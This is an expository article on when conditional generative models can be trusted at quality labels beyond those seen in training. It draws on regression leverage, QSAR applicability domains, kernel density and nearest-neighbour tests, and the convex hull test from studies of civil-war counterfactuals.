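# When conditional models can be trusted to extrapolate beyond the best supervision they saw

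## What it means to ask a model for better supervision than it saw

A conditional generative model is a machine-learning model that produces an output from an input and some extra information about what the output should be like. It is a probability distribution p(output | input, q), where q is the extra information. For example, a program that summarises news articles might take an article as its input and a reader's score from 0 to 10 as q. When q is 8, it should write the kind of summary that readers scored 8. Here q is a quality label, which is a number or description given to the model to indicate how good an output, or the supervision behind it, was.

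Conditional training uses all the summaries in a mixed dataset. The more obvious approach is to discard the poor ones and imitate the rest. In conditional training, the model learns from summaries that scored 2 as well as those that scored 8, each labeled with its score q, and the user then sets q to the best value to ask for a good summary. *Reward-Conditioned Policies* (2019) is an early example from training agents, where failed attempts are plentiful and discarding them seems wasteful.

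A user can ask a model for a summary that scores 10 even when no summary in its training data scored above 8. The quality labels that occur in training make up the observed range, and the label supplied at use is the target label. Chan, Madani and colleagues (2021) formalize this kind of request in *Deep Extrapolation for Attribute-Enhanced Generation*. Every training example has a true score below some value y, and the model has to generate new examples whose true score is above y. The researchers wanted proteins more stable than any in their dataset. Asking a return-conditioned agent for more reward than any recorded attempt collected is the same kind of request. Evaluation Conditioned Training, the method of *Teaching Models to Dream of Better Monitors through Evaluation Conditioned Training*, likewise asks language models for behaviour suited to a better evaluator than any used in training.

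*Exploring validation metrics for offline model-based optimisation with diffusion models* (2022) writes the joint distribution of designs x and scores q as p(x | q) p(q). To ask for better designs, it keeps the trained p(x | q) and replaces p(q) with a distribution with higher scores. The paper states that it is unclear how good the designs will be when the scores are much larger than those in training.

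### Where the training loss stops

Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce a loss, usually the average of −log p(output | input, q) over the training examples. Each term uses the label q of a training example, so two models that agree at every label in the observed range have the same loss, however much they disagree at a label of 10. The parameters that shape the model's output at 8 also shape its output at 10, so the model still produces something at 10, but the loss doesn't measure how good that output is.

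Asking a model for better supervision than it saw is a form of what statisticians call extrapolation. *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* (Pfister and Bühlmann, 2024) defines extrapolation as inference about a conditional quantity outside the support of the conditioning variable, which here means outside the observed range. The data do not determine the answer there, so someone has to assume that the relationship follows a fixed formula such as a straight line, that some property such as smoothness or monotonicity carries over, or that a known mechanism generates the data. Neural networks come with very few such assumptions. That helps them fill gaps between data points, but according to *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin, 2026), it also leaves their behaviour arbitrary wherever information is missing.

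"Arbitrary" here means that the data do not determine how a model extrapolates. That depends largely on its architecture. *Engression* (Shen and Meinshausen, 2023) fitted several models to a cubic curve using data between −2 and 2. Outside that interval, a linear model continued in a straight line, a forest of decision trees stayed constant, and a neural network that had matched the training data almost perfectly drifted away from the curve. Networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, extrapolate more regularly than this example suggests. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) showed that the predictions of these networks become straight lines almost as soon as they leave the training data. The straight line is correct if the true relationship is linear and the training data cover every direction,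 and usually wrong otherwise.

*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) compared networks built from three kinds of unit, each trained to fit x² between −3 and 3 and tested out to 6 on either side. All three fitted the training interval almost exactly. A ReLU network that continues along its last slope predicts about 27 at x = 6, where the true value is 36. The network of sigmoid units, whose outputs are bounded, bent towards plateaus near 20 and 23. The network of GELU units, which are standard in the transformers behind language models, followed the parabola most closely within the tested range, though it too eventually follows straight lines.

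Larger networks with high-dimensional inputs can behave differently. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) found across eight datasets that predictions drift towards a constant as inputs become less familiar, and that this constant is often close to the best single guess one could make without seeing the input. Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals in the later layers, so the network's fixed bias terms dominated the output. It is unclear how far this applies to quality labels, because Kang and colleagues changed the whole input, for instance by rotating images or adding noise, whereas typing 10 instead of 8 changes one number beside an otherwise ordinary article.

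Pretraining also matters when the label is in words. A small network given the label 10 can rely only on the trend it learned from labels 2 to 8. A language model given "this reader accepts only flawless summaries" was also pretrained on many other uses of "flawless", which may help it produce a sensible output. This assumes that the word keeps its ordinary meaning after training on the labels and that this meaning fits the task.

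### Three shapes of response curve

The response curve plots the quality a model achieves against the target label, which shows what the model does with its labels. Inside the observed range, the curve should rise if the model uses the label at all. Past the best observed label, it may keep rising, level off or fall.

*Controllable Generative Adversarial Network* (2017) describes an image generator whose output seems to keep following a trend past its training labels. The paper trained the generator on photographs of faces whose "smiling" label was either 0 or 1, then used values as high as 3 to try to get a perfect smile. It reports that the generator handled such values well. A label of −1 produced frowning or angry faces, although "angry" was never a label. The evidence is sample images, so it shows the direction in which the faces change more than how much they change.

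In *Extrapolative Controlled Sequence Generation via Iterative Refinement*, Padmakumar, Pang and colleagues (2023) used restaurant and business reviews rated 2 to 4 stars to train a model to rewrite a review to a requested rating. For targets inside that range, the rewrites reached the target rating 78% of the time (above 3.5 stars) and 77% of the time (below 2.5). For targets outside it, they did so 21% of the time (above 4.5) and 22% of the time (below 1.5).

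A model whose rewrites stall at 4 stars fails every test at 4.5 even if their quality never drops, so these results need not mean that quality fell. Padmakumar and colleagues also point out that the set-up handicapped the model, which had trained on small edits while the distant targets called for large ones. Their own method made ten small edits in a row, with a scoring model picking the best candidate each time, and succeeded in 61% of cases outside the range. A network of the same size could therefore produce reviews beyond the observed ratings, but typing in the desired rating was a poor way to get them.

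Such outputs are hard to score because the usual measures compare generated samples with real ones that have the requested label, and past the edge of the training data there are none. Demirel, Maiorca and colleagues (2026) describe this circularity in *Assessing Sample Quality in Conditional Generation under Compositional Shift*. A scoring model that has seen only 2 to 4 stars is itself extrapolating when it rates a 5-star review. Padmakumar and colleagues avoided this by removing the extreme ratings from training while letting a separate judge learn from the full set. When the withheld data are the examples labelled as best, they form a held-out top band. This lets an experimenter score an extrapolation that would otherwise be impossible to check, but only as far as the real data go.

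Arithmetic provides a clear example of levelling off. In *Logical Tasks for Measuring Extrapolation and Rule Comprehension* (2022), a transformer learned to add pairs of numbers between 500 and 1500, so every sum in training was between 1000 and 3000. It could also add some pairs with a number outside the 500 to 1500 range, but only when their sum was still between 1000 and 3000. According to the paper, this is probably because predicting a number outside those limits never helped reduce the loss.

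A curve that levels off at the best observed quality may be safe, because the outputs resemble examples that people have already seen. If that best quality is 8, a person who asks for 10 gets what a request for 8 would have produced. Engineers can impose the plateau by replacing any higher target with the highest value in the dataset. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) considers this remedy for agents and notes that it also prevents the model from going beyond its data. Levelling off does not count as extrapolation, because the request for better supervision has not improved the output. It can also cause harm if someone downstream takes an 8 for a 10.

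A drop in quality is worse, and it can be hard to notice because a model that drifts back to an average output still writes ordinary-looking summaries. Rocha and colleagues argue more generally that people are less suspicious of a prediction that stays at a plausible, middling constant than of one that becomes extreme.

### Labels for outputs and labels for supervisors

The reader's score in the summary example is an output-quality label because it grades the result itself. So is the return, the sum of rewards that an agent collects in an episode. The highest attainable value of such a label is often unknown. For example, nobody knows what the most stable possible protein would score, so we can't tell how far a given target is from the best attainable result. Some targets are impossible or nearly impossible to reach. *Bayesian Reparameterization of Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning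 with Energy-based Models* (2023) uses the example of a version of the video game Pong that ends when one player has 20 points. A user can still ask the model for a return of 20 after the agent has lost 19 points, when it has almost no chance of achieving it.

A supervisor-quality label grades the judge or demonstrator rather than the individual example. It could be the judge's error rate, a chess player's rating, or how easily flattery sways an evaluator. Good and bad examples can have the same label, since a fairly reliable judge still approves some wrong answers. An error rate can't go below zero, so the distance on that scale from the best observed supervisor to a perfect one is finite and known.

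Suppose three graders mark answers as right or wrong, and their verdicts are mistaken 40%, 30% and 20% of the time. A model learns to produce verdicts from theirs, with each verdict labeled by the grader's error rate. After training, someone sets the label to 0%, lower than any rate the model saw in training. People who oversee AI systems often have to judge work they cannot fully check, so their verdicts, like the graders', are likely to include mistakes. If the model's verdicts at 0% were reliable, fallible graders would be enough to train a judge more accurate than any of them.

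The gap between 20% and 0% is as wide as the whole observed range. If the graders' mistakes are random, a model that imitates them well gives wrong verdicts 40%, 30% and 20% of the time at the three labels, and the correct continuation is a straight line that reaches zero at zero. But other curves pass through the same points. Take

e(q) = q − (q − 20)(q − 30)(q − 40) / 2000,

where q is the label and e the model's error rate, both in per cent. Between 20 and 40 this curve never strays more than a fifth of a percentage point from the straight line, a difference that would take an enormous amount of data to detect. At a label of 0% it gives an error rate of 12%.

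Pfister and Bühlmann propose assuming that a function's slope outside the data stays within the range it takes inside. An assumption of this kind would rule out the bent curve. Between 20 and 40, the curve's slope runs from 0.9 to 1.05, and a curve that stayed within that range could be no higher than 2% at zero. The bent curve reaches 12% by turning where there are no data, and the training loss does not determine whether a trained network would turn there too.

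Statistics has a close precedent in SIMEX (simulation extrapolation), which Cook and Stefanski introduced in 1994 for data with measurement error. The statistician adds more error of known size, measures how the estimate changes, fits a curve to those changes and extrapolates it to zero error. *Methods to address measurement error in both Outcome and Covariates* (2026) stresses that success depends on choosing the right curve, whose form is known for simple linear regression but not for most other settings. Physicists do much the same with quantum computers when they deliberately add noise to a calculation and extrapolate to zero noise. *Improving Zero-Noise Extrapolation via Physically Bounded Models* (2026) also finds that accuracy depends strongly on the choice of curve. Researchers in both fields choose the curve explicitly and can defend their choice, whereas a conditional model's curve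 is implicit in the network's parameters.

Choosing a more flexible curve does not remove the difficulty. *Practical Error Suppression and Mitigation for Reliable Quantum Computing* (2026) warns that no form is best everywhere and that extrapolation amplifies sampling noise. For the graders, suppose the measurements are independent and each has a standard error of one point. A straight line through the results at 20% and 40% estimates the error at zero as 2e(20) − e(40), with a standard error of about 2.2 points. A parabola through all three results gives 6e(20) − 8e(30) + 3e(40), with a standard error of more than 10 points.

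So far we have assumed that the graders' mistakes are random. Suppose instead that one fifth of the answers are so hard to grade that all three graders misjudge them every time. The data then contain the same wrong verdicts on those answers at 40%, 30% and 20%, and the smoothest extrapolation to 0% repeats them. The response curve levels off with a fifth of the verdicts wrong, unless the model learned the correct verdicts elsewhere, such as in pretraining, and the label prompts it to use them.

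## Leverage and the applicability domain: how chemists decide when to trust a prediction

The training data do not determine what a model predicts outside the observed range, so anyone who acts on a prediction needs to know how far it lies from the data. Chemists have formal rules for this because regulators use models to judge substances that nobody has tested. These models are called quantitative structure-activity relationships, or QSARs. They predict a property of a molecule, such as its toxicity to fish, from descriptors, which are numbers that summarise the molecule's structure. Two examples are molecular weight and log Kow, which measures how much more readily a substance dissolves in octanol, an oily alcohol, than in water.

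In March 2002, an industry workshop in Setubal, Portugal, drew up principles for judging QSARs. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) tested them in eleven case studies, and its member countries agreed on a revised set of five in November 2004. Under the OECD's *Principles for the Validation, for Regulatory Purposes, of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models*, a model for regulatory use should come with "a defined domain of applicability". According to the explanatory notes, this is because QSARs are simplifications, so each predicts reliably only for certain structures, properties and mechanisms of action.

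A model's applicability domain is the region of inputs in which users can expect its predictions to be as reliable as its validation suggests. Its boundary is partly a choice. According to the OECD's *Guidance Document on the Validation of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* (2007), widening the domain provides predictions for more chemicals but also includes more unreliable ones.

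In an example from the same document, chemists know the narcotic effects of ethanol, propanol, butanol, hexanol and heptanol, and the effect is linear in molecular weight. Pentanol lies between butanol and hexanol, so it is inside the domain. Octanol is heavier than all five and methanol is lighter, so both are outside, although they belong to the same family. Molecular weight corresponds to the quality label here, and predicting octanol's effect is like requesting a target label just above the best one observed.

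The line may well hold for octanol, but similar trends have failed. In one series of aldehydes, the relationship between toxicity and log Kow breaks down above ten carbon atoms, because the larger molecules act by a different mechanism. Acrolein, the first member of another series, is considerably more toxic than the trend in the rest of that series predicts. But the OECD accepts that a model whose domain is based on mechanism can predict reliably beyond the descriptor values in its training set.

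Many published models still lack a stated applicability domain. *A Review of Quantitative Structure–Activity Relationship (QSAR) Models* (2025) found none for 32 of the thyroid disruption models it covered, about 37% of the total. Even when a model has a stated domain, the OECD asks regulators in its *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) to assess each prediction separately, because a valid model can still produce unacceptable predictions. Regulators should normally disregard a prediction if the substance is clearly outside the domain.

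### Ranges and leverage

The simplest test for whether a molecule is inside the domain is to check that each descriptor lies between its smallest and largest values in the training data. For a single quality label, this rules out every target above the best observed label. With several descriptors, the test is often too lenient because it ignores how they vary together. If all the heavy molecules in the training set were also oily, a heavy molecule that dissolves well in water could pass on both weight and oiliness without resembling any of those heavy molecules. The convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains all the training inputs, excludes many such combinations.

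Leverage takes these correlations into account in a different way. It comes from linear regression, which assumes that y = Xβ + ε. Each row of X holds a 1 and the descriptors of one training example, β contains the true coefficients, and the errors ε are independent with variance σ². The least-squares estimate of the coefficients is

b = (X′X)⁻¹X′y = β + (X′X)⁻¹X′ε,

where the prime marks a transpose. The last term is the effect of noise on the estimate, and its variance is σ²(X′X)⁻¹. The prediction for a new input x is x′b, so

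Var(x′b) = σ² x′(X′X)⁻¹x = σ² h(x).

The factor h(x) is the leverage. At a leverage of 0.25, the standard error of the prediction is half the standard deviation of a single measurement. A new measurement at x has its own noise, so it scatters around the prediction with variance σ²(1 + h(x)).

Leverage grows with distance from the centre of the training data, but more slowly in directions where the data are widely spread. Apart from an additive constant, it is proportional to the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance from the centre relative to the spread and correlations of the data.

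A training example's leverage is also the weight of its measurement in its own fitted value, and it lies between 0 and 1. The fitted values are Hy, where H = X(X′X)⁻¹X′, and the leverages are the diagonal entries of H. They add up to p, the number of coefficients, because H has the same trace as (X′X)⁻¹X′X, the p-by-p identity matrix. The average leverage of n training examples is therefore p/n. The usual warning value, 3p/n, is three times that average by convention. Some chemists count only the descriptors in p and write the same limit as 3(p + 1)/n. *Development of a QSAR model for predicting PPARα activation by PFAS* (2026), which concerns a family of persistent industrial chemicals, uses this version together with the range test.

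A Williams plot shows leverage on the horizontal axis and standardised residuals on the vertical axis, where a residual is the gap between a measured and a predicted value. The OECD guidance includes one for a model that predicts toxicity to the fathead minnow, a small fish, from log Kow alone. With 86 training chemicals and two coefficients, the warning value is 3 × 2/86, or about 0.07. Six training chemicals exceed it, as do two of the eight test chemicals.

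The plot needs both axes because a training chemical with high leverage pulls the fitted line towards itself, so its residual can be small even when its measurement is odd. An untested chemical has no residual, so only the leverage axis applies to it.

### Nine labels and a straight line

The same calculation works for a quality label. Suppose someone measures the quality achieved at the labels 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.8, once each, and fits a straight line in order to predict the quality at 1.0. With one input, the leverage formula becomes

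h(x) = 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² = 1/9 + (x − 0.4)² / 0.6.

The table compares this line with a parabola, which has one more coefficient for curvature.

| Target label | Leverage, straight line | Leverage, parabola |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| 0.8 | 0.38 | 0.66 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 1.62 |
| 1.0 | 0.71 | 3.50 |
| Warning value | 0.67 | 1.00 |

With the straight line, requests up to about 0.98 pass, and 1.0 only just fails. With the parabola, nothing above about 0.84 passes. The standard error of the prediction at 1.0 rises from 0.84σ with the line to 1.87σ with the parabola. The labels are the same in both cases, but the parabola has to estimate a bend that the straight line assumes is zero, and this amplifies noise, as it did with the three graders.

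Leverage therefore measures the variance of a prediction, assuming the model has the right form. It leaves out the error from a wrong form because the formula for h(x) contains the labels but none of the measured qualities.

Suppose the true response curve is 2x − x², which flattens as it rises and peaks at a quality of 1 when the label is 1.0. A straight line fitted at the nine labels is, on average, 1.2x + 0.093. This line is off by at most 0.093 at those labels, but it predicts 1.29 at 1.0. If each measurement has noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error of that prediction is only 0.084, much smaller than the 0.29 error from fitting a straight line to a curve. The nine measurements would probably not be enough to reveal the problem, because a standard 5% test for curvature would miss this bend about two times in three.

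The parabola would be right on average in this example. If quality instead rose in a straight line up to 0.8 and then stopped rising, the parabola would be wrong, but its leverage would be the same.

### Neighbours and density

Leverage also doesn't detect gaps in the data. If half the training labels are 0 and the other half are 0.8, leverage is lowest at 0.4, where there are no data. Nearest-neighbour tests detect such gaps by measuring the distance from a new input to the closest training examples, often averaged over five. A single cutoff can be too strict where training molecules are sparse and too loose where they are crowded, so *Defining a novel k-nearest neighbours approach to assess the applicability domain* (Sahigara, Ballabio and colleagues, 2013) adapts the thresholds to the local density of the training data.

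Chemists can also judge whether to trust a prediction by the density of training data around it. A kernel density estimate places a small hump over each training example and sums them, so the total is low wherever examples are scarce, including in gaps within the data. *Accelerated Discovery of Materials with Extreme Work Functions through Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Fidelity Screening* (2026) turned such an estimate into a distance and chose the cutoff, 0.97, that best separated reliable from unreliable predictions. At larger distances, both the predictions and the model's uncertainty estimates were less reliable.

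Chemists have many tests to choose from, and *Scikit-fingerprints* (2026), a free software library, provides eleven. Choosing a threshold is harder. In *Comparison of Different Approaches to Define the Applicability Domain of QSAR Models*, Sahigara, Mansouri and colleagues (2012) found no strict rules in the literature for setting thresholds in distance-based tests, so they tried several for each. They also compared the prediction errors for test molecules inside and outside each domain. If the molecules outside have smaller errors, the domain is probably poorly defined.

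### How well the tests find errors

Another approach is to train several models on resampled data, or from different random starting points, and treat disagreement among them as a warning. For straight-line fits, the variance across resampled fits is roughly σ²h(x), so this test misses the same errors as leverage. Forests of decision trees have a different problem, because each tree's prediction stays constant past the best observed label. If nothing else in the input changes, the trees disagree no more at a label of 10 than at 0.8.

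The most informative benchmark of these tests is *Efficiency of different measures for defining the applicability domain of classification models* (Klingspohn, Mathea and colleagues, 2017). It compares two groups of measures across ten datasets and six kinds of classifier. Novelty measures use only the distance between a molecule and the training data. Confidence measures use the classifier's output, such as the probability of the predicted class or the disagreement within an ensemble.

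One of the datasets has 6,512 molecules with results from the Ames test, which checks whether a chemical causes mutations in bacteria. Klingspohn and colleagues ranked the predictions of a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, from most to least reliable within each predicted class. They scored each ranking by the area under the ROC curve, which is higher when the wrong predictions are ranked as least reliable. With this forest's error rates, a random ranking would score 0.797 and a perfect one 0.959. The best distance measure scored 0.81, barely better than chance. Disagreement among the trees scored 0.85, and the forest's class probability scored 0.87.

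Results on the other datasets were similar. No distance measure had a better average rank than a confidence measure for any of the six classifiers. With random forests, class probability beat chance on all ten datasets, and the best distance measure did so on five. Even class probability helped little when the classifier was poor. On a dataset about liver effects, class probability scored 0.59, and the distance measures did nearly as well.

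Distance does badly in this comparison because an unusual molecule is not necessarily hard to classify. It may be far from the training data but also far from the boundary between the two classes, where the classifier labels it correctly. Many errors occur close to that boundary, where molecules from both classes are common and the distance to the training data is short.

Some networks estimate uncertainty more directly. In *Data-Driven Approach to the Design of Complexing Agents for Trivalent Transuranium Elements* (2025), Karpov, Pikulin and colleagues trained a network to predict both how strongly a molecule binds a metal and the variance of that prediction. The predicted uncertainty had a rank correlation of 0.70 with the actual error.

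These results are less encouraging for someone who wants to request a better label than any in the data. Klingspohn and colleagues mostly split each dataset at random, so the test molecules came from the same collection as the training molecules. The benchmark therefore mainly shows which measures find errors among familiar inputs. Far outside the data, confidence can be misleading, because many classifiers report higher confidence as an input moves away from the class boundary, whether or not there are data there.

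A classifier's confidence is also a poor test of whether to trust molecules that were chosen to maximise it. *PROFIS* (2025) describes a system that designs molecules by searching for those its classifier is most confident about. Its developers therefore based the applicability domain on distance from the training data, measured by average similarity to the three nearest training molecules. Asking a conditional model for the best possible label raises the same concern if the score that defines "best" is also used to decide whether to trust the result.

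### Distances inside a neural network

Raw inputs such as pixels or words make poor descriptors, since two sentences can share most of their words and differ in meaning. Researchers who work with neural networks usually measure distances between learned features instead, the numbers that the network computes from an input in its later layers. *QSAR-Guided Virtual Screening and Molecular Dynamics Reveal Olaparib as a Repurposing Lead* (2026) uses a language model trained on chemical notation to represent each molecule as 768 numbers. A molecule is inside the domain if its average distance to its five nearest training neighbours is at most 0.367. This threshold is the mean of that average distance within the training set plus two standard deviations. A separate check compares the molecules' structural fragments, and only molecules that pass both checks receive the top grade.

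Leverage carries over as well. Grasselli, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling*, show that several common uncertainty estimates have the same form. For a network whose output is a weighted sum of its last-layer features f, the variance of a prediction is approximately

α² f′(F′F + ς²I)⁻¹f.

F holds the features of the training examples, and the small term ς²I keeps the calculation stable. Without that term, this is the regression formula with α² in place of σ². It treats the network as a linear regression on fixed features, so it leaves out any error in the features themselves. The 3p/n rule carries over less easily, because the network chose the features using the same data. Grasselli and colleagues stress that users have to calibrate α on validation data, and if those data stop at a label of 0.8, they provide no calibration at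 1.0.

Learned features can also hide the difference that the test is supposed to find. *Decodable but Not Accessible* (2026) compared two collections of skin-lesion images, one from the same source as the training data and one from elsewhere. The Mahalanobis distance should have been larger for the unfamiliar collection, but its median was smaller in all 13 saved versions of the networks. In one group of networks, the medians were 8.57 for the unfamiliar images and 13.50 for the familiar ones. These networks were trained with an unusual objective, meant to disentangle their features, so the reversal may be less common elsewhere. Still, it shows that a short distance in feature space doesn't guarantee that the data are familiar.

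Leverage can also miss an extreme quality label because the label is usually a small part of the input. Suppose a linear model takes 100 uncorrelated features of a news article together with a quality label, and that the labels 0 to 0.8 are equally common and unrelated to the features. The model has 102 coefficients, so the warning value is 306/n. For a typical article, the 100 features and the constant contribute about 101/n to the leverage. Raising the label from 0.8 to 1.0 adds only 3/n, far less than the ordinary variation between articles. A typical article would fail the test only if its label exceeded 4, five times the best one observed. Anyone who uses such a test on a conditional model should therefore check the label separately.

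### The area of applicability

Environmental scientists have a partial remedy for this. They often train models on field measurements from a limited number of sites and then predict values for a whole continent, much of which may look unlike any of the sites. In 2021 Hanna Meyer and Edzer Pebesma proposed mapping the area of applicability, where the model's estimated error should still hold. Their dissimilarity index compares locations by predictors such as rainfall or temperature, each weighted by its importance in the model. It divides the distance from a location to the nearest training site by the average distance between training sites. With the same weighting, a quality label that strongly affects the output would count for more than an article feature that hardly matters.

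Researchers set the threshold using cross-validation, in which they repeatedly set aside part of the data, train on the rest and test on the part set aside. They calculate the index for each training site relative to the sites used to train the model that predicted it. The threshold is the largest value after excluding outliers.

A model's test score depends on how researchers divide the data. *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling* (Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer, 2026) cites a global map of the abundance of nematodes (tiny worms). The model appeared to explain 46% of the variation when the test sites were chosen at random, and 19% when whole regions were set aside. Random test sites often have close neighbours in the training data, which makes them easy to predict. Setting aside whole regions can be too hard a test if most of the map lies near a training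 site.

Linnenbrink and colleagues recommend splitting the data so that the distances between test and training sites resemble those between prediction and training sites. The best of the nine observed labels is 0.8 and the target is 1.0, a gap of 0.2. A test across the same gap would hold out the labels 0.7 and 0.8, fit the line to the labels up to 0.6, and check how well it predicts quality at 0.8. If the true curve is 2x − x², the line overshoots at 0.8 by 0.21 on average, which repeated measurements would reveal. But if quality rises in a straight line up to 0.8 and levels off only after that, the line will pass the test and still be wrong at 1.0.

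## The convex hull test: from civil-war counterfactuals to high-dimensional data

Political scientists often use statistical models to ask about situations that never occurred, such as a civil war in which the United Nations stayed away. A model gives an answer even when the situation is very unlike its data. In *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals* (2006), King and Zeng proposed first checking whether the situation lies inside the convex hull of the data, where prediction is interpolation, or outside it, where prediction is extrapolation.

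King and Zeng (2007), in *When Can History Be Our Guide?*, applied this test to a study by Michael Doyle and Nicholas Sambanis, who had collected data on 124 civil wars since the Second World War. Seven of these wars had a multidimensional UN operation, which includes civilian tasks such as economic reconstruction and election oversight. Doyle and Sambanis fitted a regression to 122 of the wars and estimated that such an operation multiplied the odds of a successful peace by 23, holding ten other variables constant.

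That estimate implicitly compares each war with a version of itself in which the UN made the opposite choice. For each of the 122 wars, King and Zeng reversed the UN variable and left everything else unchanged. None of the 122 counterfactuals lay inside the hull. On average, only 1.3% of the real wars, fewer than two, were close to a given counterfactual. They measured closeness by taking the difference between two wars on each variable, dividing it by that variable's range in the data, and averaging over the variables. They counted a war as close if the result was below 0.11.

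Peace treaties are one reason for this. All seven wars with an operation had a treaty, but only about 20% of the others did. For most of the wars, the counterfactual therefore requires an operation without a treaty, and the data contain no such case.

King and Zeng then added one term to the regression, which let the effect of an operation depend on how long the war had lasted. The two models gave nearly the same predictions for all but six of the real wars, but their counterfactual predictions had little in common. Where the original model gave a 50% chance of success, the new one could give almost anything between 0 and 100%.

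In the original model, an operation multiplies the odds by 23 however long the war lasted. With the extra term, the published coefficients imply a factor of about 2 after a one-year war and about 110 after a ten-year war. The original model therefore suggests that the UN should give priority to the shortest wars, where the new model predicts almost no benefit. King and Zeng do not prefer either model, because both are consistent with the theory behind the study and fit about equally well. Sambanis and Doyle replied that their model fits better. King and Zeng answer in *Detecting Model Dependence in Statistical Inference* that this claim relies on the most favourable of fourteen measures of fit.

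### The test as a linear programme

Working out the whole hull is impractical with many variables. The number of faces can grow roughly as n to the power k/2 for n cases and k variables, which is about 300 billion for 122 wars and 11 variables. King and Zeng avoid this by using the fact that a point x lies inside the hull exactly when it is a weighted average of the data points. The test looks for weights w₁, …, wₙ such that

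w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ = x,  w₁ + … + wₙ = 1,  and every wᵢ ≥ 0.

This is a linear programme, a type of problem that standard software can solve quickly. Here the software only has to determine whether any solution exists, rather than find the best one as it usually does.

Suppose a conditional model saw its best supervision only on easy tasks. Its training data are three (difficulty, quality label) points: (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). A user requests a quality of 0.8 on a task of difficulty 0.8. Both numbers are within their observed ranges, but the request is outside the convex hull. Matching the difficulty requires a weight of 0.8 on the second point, and matching the quality requires a weight of 0.8 on the third. The first point would then need a weight of −0.6 for the weights to sum to 1, and the hull doesn't allow negative weights.

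The sum of difficulty and quality never exceeds 1 in the training data, but it is 1.6 for the request, so the request is outside the hull. At difficulty 0.8, the hull contains only quality labels up to 0.2. For any point outside the hull, some weighted sum of the coordinates is higher at that point than at any point in the data.

Suppose the model achieved exactly the requested quality at all three training points. The achieved quality might equal the label, q, at every difficulty d, or it might equal q(1 − d), in which case the label has less effect on harder tasks and none on the hardest. Both formulas fit the training points perfectly because they differ by dq, which is zero at all three. For the request, the first formula predicts 0.8 and the second predicts 0.16. As with the civil wars, the data do not determine how two variables interact because one combination of them is missing.

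Rudolph, Inose and colleagues (2025), in *Everything all at once*, found the same pattern in pesticide data. They considered halving people's exposure to one class of insecticides while leaving exposure to certain fungicides unchanged. The new insecticide values were all within the observed range, but many pairs of values fell outside the hull because few people had high fungicide exposure and low insecticide exposure. Rudolph and colleagues recommend reducing the size of such a change until the data support it. The equivalent for a conditional model is to choose a lower target label for harder tasks.

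A target label higher than any in training is outside the hull for every task, because an average cannot exceed the largest value in it. The hull test is therefore most useful when the label is within the observed range but unusual for the task.

### When almost everything is outside

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, object that the test loses its meaning when the data have many dimensions. They argue that in any dataset with more than 100 dimensions, a new point almost surely falls outside the hull, even when it comes from the same source as the training data. Even the small colour photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset, have 3,072 dimensions.

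To see why, suppose each point has 100 independent coordinates, all normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A typical new point is about 10 units from the centre. It can be inside the hull only if at least one training point lies at least that far out along the same direction. A training point's position along any one direction is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, so it exceeds 10 with a probability of about 8 × 10⁻²⁴. Even with a billion training points, the chance that any of them reaches that far is less than 10⁻¹⁴.

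When there are fewer training points than dimensions, the hull is flat and a new point almost never falls in it. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) concludes that computing the hull is then "ultimately useless". *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) also points out that models of such data must extrapolate even to handle ordinary test examples. Image classifiers handle ordinary test examples well, so being outside the hull does not by itself make a prediction unreliable.

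The objection partly applies to the civil wars too. Sambanis and Michaelides (2008), in *A Comment on Diagnostic Tools for Counterfactual Inference*, used simulated data to show that King and Zeng's tests often detect extrapolation where it poses no risk of bias. If the 11 variables were independent and normally distributed, more than half of the real wars would each lie outside the hull of the other 121. The finding that all the counterfactuals lay outside is therefore less striking than it seems. The disagreement between the two regressions is better evidence that the data could not answer the question. King and Zeng (2009), in *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals*, accept that their measures may be too conservative if their critics' modelling assumptions are correct, but say that researchers are usually uncertain of such assumptions.

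One way to reduce the number of dimensions is to compute the hull from a network's learned features instead of the raw inputs. This helps only if there are very few features. In *Over-parameterization* (2022), test images still fell outside the hull in a space of 64 learned features.

Another option is to measure how far outside the hull a point is. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) compared the CIFAR-10 images with versions whose pixel values had been shuffled at random. Test images were outside the hull in both cases, but the real ones were much closer to it. Distance therefore separates the two cases, which a yes-or-no test would treat alike. In the difficulty and quality example, the nearest point of the hull to (0.8, 0.8) is (0.5, 0.5), about 0.42 away.

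A third option is to include only the quality label and a few task variables, such as difficulty and length. A request outside this smaller hull is also outside any hull that includes additional variables, because each one adds an equation that the weights must satisfy. A request inside the smaller hull may still be unsafe, because an omitted variable may change the effect of the label.

A target above the best observed label is outside the convex hull because of the label alone. Image classifiers succeed on new photographs outside the hull, but that gives little reason to expect success here. A photograph is outside because of its position across thousands of dimensions, most of which hardly affect the right answer, whereas the quality label is a single dimension meant to change the output.

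### Assumptions that make extrapolation possible

When a question lies far from the data, King and Zeng advise researchers to collect closer data, change the question, or find a theory that favours one model over the others, though they add that few theories imply a specific formula. Wei, Zampetakis and Sous (2026), in *Extrapolation across Phase Transitions with Polynomial and Kernel Regression*, show why some restriction on the error function is necessary. They divide a model's mean squared error in the extrapolation region by that in the training region. If the error can be any function, this ratio has no upper limit, because the error could be zero throughout the training region and large outside it.

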